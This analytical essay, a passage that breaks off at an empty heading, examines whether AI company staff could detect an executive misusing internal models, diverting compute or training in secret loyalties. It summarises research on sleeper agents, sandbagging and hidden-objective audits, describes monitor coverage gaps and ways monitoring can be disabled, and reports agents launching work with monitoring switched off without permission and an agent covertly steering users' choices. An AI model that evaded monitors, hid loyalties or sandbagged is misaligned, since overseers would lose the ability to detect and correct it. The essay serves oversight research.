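Some evidence points the other way. The same letter described an earlier culture at OpenAI that encouraged people to speak freely and disagree about safety. The Axios story appeared more than six weeks after the dismissals, so fear had not silenced everyone. But most of its sources stayed anonymous, and talking secretly to a reporter doesn't help a colleague who has the rest of the evidence.

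### Evaluators with staff laptops

By contrast, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), less than a week after OpenAI's statement, that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on similar risks. The company cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance.

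METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the extent and the limits of such access. To assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR looked at test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewed researchers, between August and the end of October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the details might help other developers move faster.

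METR had also read two versions of the same Anthropic report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa notes that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the company had passed that factor overall. The difference is small and looks like honest uncertainty, but nobody who had only the public version could have noticed it.

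The evidence from the other companies covers what they showed to evaluators. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR was studying whether AI agents could start running without human permission, not looking for misuse by executives. Its access also doesn't show which employees can use those models. Google's staff may know a good deal about its models, even though many of them did not know in May that the company had signed a classified contract with the Pentagon.

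Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was not among the four. METR let participants withdraw silently before they approved the use of their private information, so xAI may have withdrawn or declined to take part, or METR may never have asked it.

METR also depended on each company to identify its most capable model. The people who prepared the material could show METR only the models they knew about. The same limit applies to the researchers with Anthropic laptops. If the company's leaders kept a project secret from its risk assessment teams, evaluators with the same access would probably miss it too, unless someone working on the project told them.

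## Could staff tell that an internal AI model was being misused?

A chief executive who wanted to misuse AI might not need a secret project. They could use the same internal model as everyone else, and the best place for colleagues to look for this misuse would be the records of how people use the model. Or they could order someone to train a secret loyalty into the model, which is more likely to show up in tests of the model or in its training data than in those records.

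### What a usage record contains

A company that runs its own model can keep a full record of every session, including the user's account, the time, the model version, and every request and answer. If the model was working as an agent, the record would also list the commands it ran and the files it opened. An engineer who can read a project's records may be able to check what a manager says the project is for, which they couldn't do if they saw only how many chips it used.

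Companies don't necessarily keep all of this or study what they keep. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns of use, which suggests that not every company already does both.

Most employees probably can't read the logs of their colleagues' sessions with an internal model. The logs contain trade secrets and private matters, so a company has good reasons to restrict them. At OpenAI, alerts about internal coding agents go to the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team, according to IT Brief UK. Employees outside those teams could go years without seeing an alert, even if they work closely with the chief executive.

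### How automated review works

No team of people could read all the sessions, so companies use other AI models as monitors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. OpenAI's monitors reportedly read the full history of a conversation within 30 minutes after it ends and alert staff if something looks wrong. At Anthropic, more AI models filter and summarise the flagged sessions before a person sees them.

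Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 sessions a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of these. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million sessions a week, of which people read roughly one in every one to two million. Over five months, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity.

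Fifty sessions a week could be enough if the monitors pick the right ones. Some evidence suggests that monitors work. OpenAI said its monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others they might have missed. In another case that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the agent took another two and a half hours.

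Human review has been tested less than the automated monitors. Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real agent sessions to see whether the two companies' monitors would catch them, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review the alerts. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its summaries or its human review.

These systems are also designed mainly to catch a model that deceives its users, sabotages research or gets around restrictions. When a chief executive misuses a model, the model may be doing exactly what its user wants. If it gave a clear and accurate answer to a question about how to discredit a judge, it would not appear to be misbehaving. A company could set its monitors to flag harmful requests from staff as well, as it might for customers, but figures on how well they catch rogue agents would not show how well they catch those requests.

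### When the pattern matters more than the request

Over two months, a chief executive might ask an internal model to summarise a country's emergency laws, profile the members of a parliamentary committee, draft articles critical of the electoral commission, and list the officials who could delay a court order. A lobbyist or company lawyer could have an ordinary reason to make any one of these requests. Someone who saw all four, with no lobbying campaign or court case to explain them, would have better grounds for concern.

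Suppose again, for illustration, that one project in a thousand is a cover for misuse, and that each odd request is 1.5 times as likely to come from such a project as from an honest one. A single request raises the probability of misuse from 0.1% to about 0.15%, which no reviewer would act on. Twenty such requests would raise it to about 77% if they were independent. The true figure would be much lower, because an honest lobbying campaign also produces a run of related requests. But a reviewer who sees the whole run still learns far more than one who sees each request alone.

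A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't make this connection. It would have to group sessions by person or project and compare them over weeks, so it matters whether companies analyse patterns of use as well as log them. Grouping sessions could be hard, because an executive might use an assistant's account or give one instruction to an agent that divides the work among many others. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and a reviewer who opened one agent's session might not see who had started the work.

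### Who reviews the chief executive?

Pistillo and colleagues describe no rule that includes executives in this monitoring or exempts them, but they do describe gaps in its coverage. Anthropic's figures are for its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI says it monitors most, but not all, of the settings in which it uses frontier models. An executive with a private copy of a model might be outside both companies' monitoring even if nobody had decided to exempt them.

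Leaders might also be able to switch the monitoring off. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that senior executives are unusually dangerous partly because they can bypass security and monitoring requirements. AI agents at OpenAI have, without permission, launched work with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitors. A chief executive could presumably order an engineer to disable monitoring too.

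Published security plans mostly address threats from people less senior than a company's leaders. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that defending against "sophisticated insiders" required more security than it had so far achieved. A chief executive might not need sophisticated methods to get around a company's defences, since many of the people who run them take orders from the chief executive.

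Even so, monitoring gives a few people a chance to notice misuse. A reviewer who opened the sessions in the example above would have the executive's own words, which are much stronger evidence than a code name or a chip count. The executive might say that the work was research into political risk, and the reviewer would then need to check with someone else. An engineer who maintains the logs might also notice that one account had stopped appearing in them. That wouldn't reveal what the executive was doing, but James Baker noticed a similarly odd exception in the warrant applications. Tamper-proof records would make such an exception harder to hide.

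### Experiments with hidden objectives

An AI model trained to be secretly loyal to the chief executive could favour the executive while helping an engineer, a civil servant or another AI system. The executive's own sessions after training might therefore contain nothing suspicious. To detect the loyalty, staff would have to question the model, examine its internal activity or check how the company trained it. Researchers have tried all three methods on models in which they had planted hidden behaviour.

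The "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024 showed that a hidden behaviour could survive safety training, and some training meant to remove it could hide it instead. Some of the same researchers soon found that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could pick out these particular models. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a more realistic test. They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its training was scored, and then to conceal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it.

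*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a model they were given. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that direct questions about the objective failed under realistic conditions, while tools that break down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts could recover it. This is good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective when asked to look for one, but employees may have no reason to start looking.

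Later experiments were less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperformed. Leaders could keep a powerful model to themselves by making it look weak in this way. The disguised models imitated weaker ones well enough to evade tests that examined only their answers. Harmless quirks in other models caused false alarms, and the auditors had trouble interpreting measurements of the models' internal activity.

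Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which the researchers counted as a success if any guess was right.

Lamerton and Roger tested secret loyalty more directly by training three small public models to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations that met the intended conditions. They almost never did it for a different politician, or when the user did not already hold the relevant extreme views.

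| Experiment | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation with the model | Right in 35.5% of investigations |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation, plus a second AI that wrote many varied prompts | Right in 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the method |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation, plus a tool for reading or altering internal activity | 46.9% on the easiest models, against 40.2% with conversation alone; little gain or a loss on the others |
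| Taylor and colleagues | No permission to train the models | Classified one model in five correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | Permission to train the models | Classified two in five correctly |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared prompts, without the politician's name | Loyalty appeared in 0% of answers |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared prompts, with the politician's name | 0% to 17% of answers, depending on the method and model |

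More access did not always help Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator. When it used tools that examined internal activity, it sometimes followed false leads or failed to interpret a good clue. How the researchers had trained the models mattered more. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator was right 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a model secretly loyal to a chief executive would resemble.

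The right method could still make hidden behaviours much easier to detect. One such behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through conversation, but with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to test how it treated people from different companies. A similar method might reveal special treatment of a chief executive.

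Employees who suspect their chief executive already have a name to test. Having the name helped auditors when Lamerton and Roger tested models trained to be loyal to a politician, but most methods still produced the loyal behaviour rarely or never. An automated auditor that was also given the conditions that set off the behaviour saw it in 40% to 50% of its tests of the three main models. However, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of tests even before any loyalty training, so auditors had to compare the politician with others to tell whether the training had made a model loyal. In one such comparison, 18% of answers favoured the right politician and 4% to 8% favoured the alternatives.

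These experiments can't give a detection rate for a frontier company. Lamerton and Roger used models much smaller than the ones such companies build, and did not try tools that examine the models' internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as their investigator. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but a stronger model under investigation might also hide its loyalty better. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one called Hacker-Opus. They also note that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

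### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they checked the training data. They mixed their loyalty examples with ordinary conversations, drew a random sample of 100, and asked an AI model to rate how worrying each one was on a scale of one to five. When loyalty examples made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for five of the seven items with the top rating. At 6.25% they accounted for three of five, and at about 3%, one of three.

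The numbers are tiny, but one clear example of a model learning to promote violence for a politician would be enough to start an investigation. The checker missed some loyalty examples. At the highest share, a random sample of 100 would contain about twelve, so the checker gave the top rating to fewer than half of them. At the lowest share, the sample would contain about three, so it gave the top rating to perhaps a third.

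In a real model's training data, the share of planted examples could be much smaller. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A flexible loyalty would probably need more examples, but a checker that sampled 100 documents from a huge collection would still probably miss them all. It would have to read everything, and even that might fail, because researchers have passed traits to models through training data that looks harmless.

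Employees have an advantage over outside auditors because some of them prepare the data and write the training code. A chief executive who wanted to train a model to misbehave would have to hide the training examples from those people or persuade them that the examples were for something else, such as a safety test. Researchers do train models to misbehave for safety tests, so the explanation would be plausible. Someone who knew which data belonged to the experiment and which went into the company's main model would be in the best position to notice a mistake or a lie.

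### What outside users noticed about Grok

Outside users also test public models. In 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed altered instructions within days. The company gives the model these written instructions before a conversation, and they are easier to change and to expose than a trained loyalty. The incidents do not prove that xAI's leaders were plotting anything, because an altered instruction doesn't show who asked for it or why.

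An internal-only model lacks the wide range of users that a popular chatbot has. Those users ask about almost every subject and compare strange answers in public, and most don't work for the company, so they don't have to fear losing their jobs for speaking up.

A company's own staff could number in the thousands, but they use internal models for a narrow range of work. Engineers could ask a model to fix code all day for months without raising a subject that would trigger a political loyalty in it. Lamerton and Roger's models behaved almost normally outside the intended conditions, so heavy use alone would have revealed little.

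### Could anyone insert a loyalty unnoticed?

Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that it would be "very difficult" to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. They meant a model that works flexibly for its real master in many kinds of situations, which is harder to achieve than a few planted responses to rare triggers. The deceptive models of the time were basic and easy to expose, and training one took a lot of technical work.

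Lamerton and Roger's results don't contradict this. They used about 60,000 invented conversations to train a narrow loyalty into public models, and they didn't have to hide it from colleagues. The loyalty was hard to detect by questioning the models afterwards, but a chief executive would first have to hide it from the people who build and test a frontier model.

Davidson and colleagues expect automated AI research to remove many of those people. A chief executive with exclusive access to capable AI researchers could order them to do all the work, which might leave few humans to oversee it. The first loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on hidden tampering with training data, describes the danger as potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI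 research.

This automation has moved quickly since Davidson and colleagues wrote. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous, so people still witnessed the work, though they did less of it themselves. Pistillo and colleagues think the companies expect to hand the whole process over to AI in 2027 or 2028.

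Supervisors may also be easy to steer. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people used an AI agent that had secretly been assigned to favour one option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't give the share who would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear. Still, a human supervisor's approval is weak evidence that a loyal agent has not influenced the decision.

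*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives several reasons for optimism. Later training might remove a secret loyalty, so the person who inserts it has to make it last. That person will probably want to test whether it worked, and others might find the same test. Defenders can also practise inserting loyalties and learn what traces this leaves. If other companies have models of similar quality, those models can check the suspect model's work, since they are unlikely to be loyal to the same person.

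The essay also estimates that auditors should treat only about 25 people as likely beneficiaries, or up to 2,000 if they include technical staff with access to training. Lamerton and Roger warn that testing many names against many possible triggers would be too expensive. But testing 25 names with 40 possible triggers, 20 times per combination, would take 20,000 conversations, very few for a company that runs tens of millions a week. Guessing the right trigger, or getting permission to test for loyalty to the chief executive, would be a bigger obstacle than cost.

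Davidson and colleagues think detection could get better as AI improves, especially if auditors can see the training data. They worry that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or that the company will deny them access on security grounds. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* notes that any large model contains a lot of information about well-known people, so it may be hard to tell from its internal activity whether it serves one of them or just recognises the name. It adds that someone who can tamper with the training process might also tamper with the AI monitor.

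If AI systems do most of the research, a chief executive will probably still have to tell them what to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that these instructions would have to be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work, so defenders could focus on what humans type to AI systems and ignore most of what the systems produce. That would leave much less to search, and the instructions could be the clearest evidence available. But they would be in the chief executive's own usage logs, which few employees can read and which the chief executive may be able to switch off.

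## Could staff notice computing power being diverted?

A chief executive who switched off the usage logs would still need chips to run the model. Somebody has to assign those chips, and the company has to pay for them.

### Who divides up the chips

Frontier companies use compute to train new models, run experiments on how to train them better, and run finished models for customers (inference). OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the split was roughly even by 2025, and that in 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs that produce a model.

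Experiments are probably the easiest place to hide a project. A final training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, and colleagues expect to see a model at the end of it. Finance staff can compare the chips that serve customers with the money those customers pay. But many experiments fail, so a research project that uses a lot of compute and produces no visible result looks normal.

OpenAI's leaders set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who need more before the next budget can ask for extra "flex" compute. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) says researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", as they do at other large technology companies. A chief executive who wanted chips for a private project might therefore be able to approve a request for them instead of taking them secretly.

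Several groups can each see part of how a company buys and uses computing power. Engineers who run the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, can probably see how large each job is, how long it runs and whose account it belongs to. The finance team knows what the company pays each supplier. The suppliers know how many chips the company rents and how much electricity those chips use. None of these people needs to know what a project is for to see these things, just as Truman's staff could see that the Hanford plant was expensive without knowing what it made.

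Most researchers probably see little beyond their own team's share of computing power, and even senior people disagree about the totals. Ten current and former OpenAI employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. The company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of the compute. Both sides could be right if they count different projects as foundational. A researcher who knew only one team's allocation couldn't tell how the total was divided.

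### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. It publicly promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives helped make the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike had already said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

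These people knew what the team had asked for, roughly what it got and who had refused its requests. They don't seem to have told Kahn which projects got the chips instead. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", so the chips most likely went to products. Nobody suggested that they went to an illegitimate project, but if an executive had diverted them to one, the team would have received the same refusals.

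Unlike most teams, the Superalignment team could compare its allocation with a public promise, but it was still hard to say exactly when OpenAI had broken that promise. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the last year. Under the last schedule, giving the team very few chips in its first year would not yet have broken the promise.

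Office politics made the shortage harder to interpret. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to get the team its share. Since disputes between executives can also leave a team short of compute, an unusual allocation is weak evidence that leaders are secretly diverting it.

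### What could one percent of the chips do?

Suppose a leader diverted one percent of a company's chips. Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing chips. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory, and the forecast assumes that companies get 40% of that in practice, so the whole fleet would perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI needed as many operations as a person to do the same work, dividing one percent of the fleet's capacity by the brain's would show how many human workers the diverted chips could match.

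The table repeats the calculation for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's central estimate of the fleet's size and the same 40% figure.

| | Forecast for 2030 | OpenAI, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 100 million | 1.74 million |
| Operations per second | about 10²³ | about 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| One percent of those operations | 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Workers, if a brain performs 10¹⁷ | 10,000 | 140 |
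| Workers, if a brain performs 10¹³ | 100 million | 1.4 million |

The answers vary so widely because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. Davidson and colleagues think the lower estimates of the brain's computation are more plausible, which would mean more AI workers. Each one could also work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as the average American works.

Both columns assume that AI can match top human experts while using computation as efficiently as a brain, that the leader uses the whole one percent to run copies of the model, and that the number of operations is what limits how many copies can run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* instead bases its estimates for AI research agents on memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data. This could give quite different numbers.

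Spending gives a better idea of what one percent of compute could do with today's models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and one percent of that is $500 million a year, or about $57,000 an hour. The cost of running an agent depends on the model and how long it thinks. At an assumed $10 an hour per agent, one percent would run about 5,700 agents around the clock. It would run about 57,000 at $1 an hour and 570 at $100. For comparison, Anthropic had about 30,000 of its own research and engineering agents in August.

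A leader might need far fewer agents. At $10 an hour, 500 agents working all year on a political campaign would cost about $44 million, less than 0.1% of OpenAI's compute budget. An executive who only wanted a model's advice on how to weaken a court would use no more compute than any other busy employee. Training a secret loyalty into an existing model might not need much compute either, judging by Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Compute records are therefore much more likely to reveal a large hidden workforce, or the training of a separate frontier model, than these smaller kinds of misuse.

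### Would one percent stand out?

Even a large diversion of computing power could be hard to notice when a company's fleet is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025, an average of 17,000 about every five days. That amount was about one percent of the year-end fleet, and it needed as much power as roughly 15,000 American homes.

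Ordinary business decisions also move more than one percent of a company's compute. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, and moved the chips to coding and business products. Sacra's *OpenAI reallocates GPUs to coding and enterprise* estimates that video had been using $15 million of compute a day. Over a year, that is about 11 percent of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

An allocation large enough to shock other teams at OpenAI in 2023 could have gone unnoticed in the company's total computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. The Superalignment pledge of 20% would have been about 21,000 of those, or just over 1% of OpenAI's total two years later. The pledge may have covered more than this, because a company can secure chips before it has them.

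Outsiders could not see a diversion of this size. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that companies rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so the group often has to estimate from electricity and spending. Its 90% range for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, a gap more than fifty times as large as the diversion. Some researchers propose that companies publish their compute use, but a one percent diversion would show only if companies broke the figures down by project.

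An engineer with access to the scheduler has much better data. A single project using 17,000 chips would probably be near the top of a list sorted by size, though it would be harder to spot if its jobs ran under several names. The engineer could also compare the list with the budget the executives approved. Chips that no approved project accounts for would be a serious discrepancy. But if the chief executive had approved the project under a vague description, the comparison would show no discrepancy.

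### Progress without new hardware

Outsiders have often tracked AI progress by watching companies buy chips and build data centres. Stix and colleagues argue that this could stop working once AI systems do most AI research, because a company might improve its models very quickly through better software alone.

Better methods currently reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If AI researchers raised that factor to nine, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because the square root of nine is three. It could do this without a new building or power contract that might alert outsiders.

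This argument applies to outsiders, because employees who used the models every day would notice them improving unless leaders kept the improved versions to themselves. But faster software progress would also make chip records less useful to staff. If training methods became nine times as efficient in a year, a project that kept the same one percent of the company's chips could train a model that would have needed nine percent a year earlier, and engineers watching its allocation would see no change.

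The number of chips is already an unreliable guide to how much AI labour a project has. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, but computing capacity only 2.6 times. The same computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

A small group might still struggle to get far ahead of its colleagues through software alone. Researchers usually have to run experiments to find better methods, which is why so much of OpenAI's research compute has gone to experiments. A secret team doing its own research would probably need many chips, which would appear in the scheduler. The team could save compute by borrowing methods discovered elsewhere in the company, but those would give it no advantage over its colleagues.

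### Rival teams and suppliers

A leader who diverted chips would have to take them from someone else. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had been short of compute for many years. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

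Some of the people who lose these arguments are senior. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in January 2026 after leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and after a stand-off with the company's chief scientist, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times. Someone in that position has a strong reason to ask which projects are getting the chips, and may know enough about those projects to notice one that makes no scientific sense.

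A shortage of computing power also gives leaders a believable excuse for refusing requests. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, Brockman said in a video OpenAI posted online that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research. A team that hears this after a refusal has little reason to doubt it. Researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused, or received too little compute to test their ideas. If dozens of teams were disappointed, staff would find it hard to tell which refusal, if any, was helping to hide a diversion.

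Suppliers keep records that a chief executive can't edit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic has more suppliers. A draft of its stock market filing lists future commitments that include $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026).

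Staff may not learn much from the bills, however. A company that leases chips for years generally pays the same amount however it uses them, so moving one percent of them to another project would not change the bill. Companies now commit to large amounts of capacity in advance. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

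A leader who rented extra chips outside the normal contracts would leave a clearer trail, because someone would have to sign an agreement and pay the invoices. Those payments could still be hard to spot among so many other large ones. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 was close to $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, so an extra one percent would have cost about $100 million. A finance employee might ask what the money was for, and the supplier could confirm that the chips existed, but probably not what the company was doing with them.

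Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. Misuse there might leave fewer records with outside suppliers. But more of the people looking after the chips might work for Anthropic, and one of them could notice a locked room, as Mark Klein did at AT&T.

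## How many people would have to know?

A chief executive who diverted a large share of a company's chips would probably need help from engineers and finance staff, and any of them could talk. People often argue against conspiracy theories in the same way, saying that if so many people had taken part, someone would have talked by now. Grimes (2016) turned this argument into a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to show that scientists could not have faked the moon landings or invented climate change, but the formula applies to any secret that several people share.

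### The chance of a leak

Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance of exposure within t years is then:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p, and all N people keep it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this probability as a constant yearly rate of leaks. If leaks occur at random at that rate, the exponential term is the chance of going t years without one.

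Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had been exposed. In 2013, the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme, which had been secret for about six years. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis for 25 years, until the health official Peter Buxtun exposed them in 1972. The FBI had known for six years that some of its forensic work was unsound when Frederic Whitehurst, one of its scientists, made this public.

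Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He used the largest plausible headcounts for the number of insiders: all 30,000 NSA employees, 6,700 public health officers and 500 FBI forensic staff. These assumptions give a p of about 4 in a million for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI. Grimes used the PRISM figure, the lowest, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

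The table shows the chance of exposure within five years.

| Each insider's yearly chance of leaking | 1,000 insiders | 100 insiders | 10 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million (PRISM) | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 245 in a million (FBI) | 66% | 11% | 1% |
| 4 in a thousand | 99% | 81% | 18% |

The last row uses a p a thousand times larger than Grimes's. This is less extreme than it sounds, because Grimes admits that far fewer than 30,000 people would have known about PRISM, and the same method would give roughly this value if only 30 had known.

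"On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs" (Grimes, 2016) states in its abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. That doesn't follow from the paper's lowest estimate of the chance that any one insider exposes the secret in a given year. At that rate, 1,000 insiders would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. Grimes finds that a moon landing hoax would have been exposed by now because he counts all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 as insiders.

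### What the formula misses

Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out a mathematical error. Grimes's curves for groups that shrink as their members die showed the chance that the secret was already out eventually falling, even though a leak can't be undone. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the risk over time. The table assumes a constant number of insiders, so the error does not affect it. Another reader objected that three cases were too few, especially when one gave a p more than 50 times as large as the others. The journal's editor replied that no estimates had existed before.

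*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes more damaging criticisms. All three of the secrets Grimes uses came out, so they can't show how many others never did. The historical cases of misuse have the same problem. Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. But Mark Klein and two NSA employees had revealed some of the agency's surveillance before Snowden did, and little happened until Snowden produced documents. A group that included a health service employee wrote to two newspapers about Tuskegee and got no response. Hagen wants people to judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, and some of the article's other examples, such as supposed confessions to a part in President Kennedy's assassination, are much weaker.

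Hagen also takes up the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst worked near the wrongdoing and found out about it. Grimes says the formula covers only leaks by participants, yet he estimated p from these three discoveries by colleagues, using the headcounts of whole organisations. Anyone applying the same method to an AI company should arguably count the whole staff, though the formula itself doesn't determine whom to count. For a company of 5,000, the lowest p gives about a 10% chance of exposure in five years if all staff are counted, but 0.02% if only ten plotters are.

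When the group is small, discovery by colleagues probably matters more than leaks. If colleagues uncovered such plots at an average rate of one every ten years (an invented figure), the formula's five-year chance of exposure for ten insiders would rise from 0.02% to 39% at the lowest p, and from 18% to 50% at the highest. Telling fewer people reduces the risk of leaks, but an engineer outside the group could still notice that chips are missing.

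Grimes and Hagen do agree about small groups. Grimes thinks conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people know, not because those people are unusually discreet. Hagen thinks even a large operation may need only a few people who understand it, though the number depends on the work.

### Secrecy and complicated work

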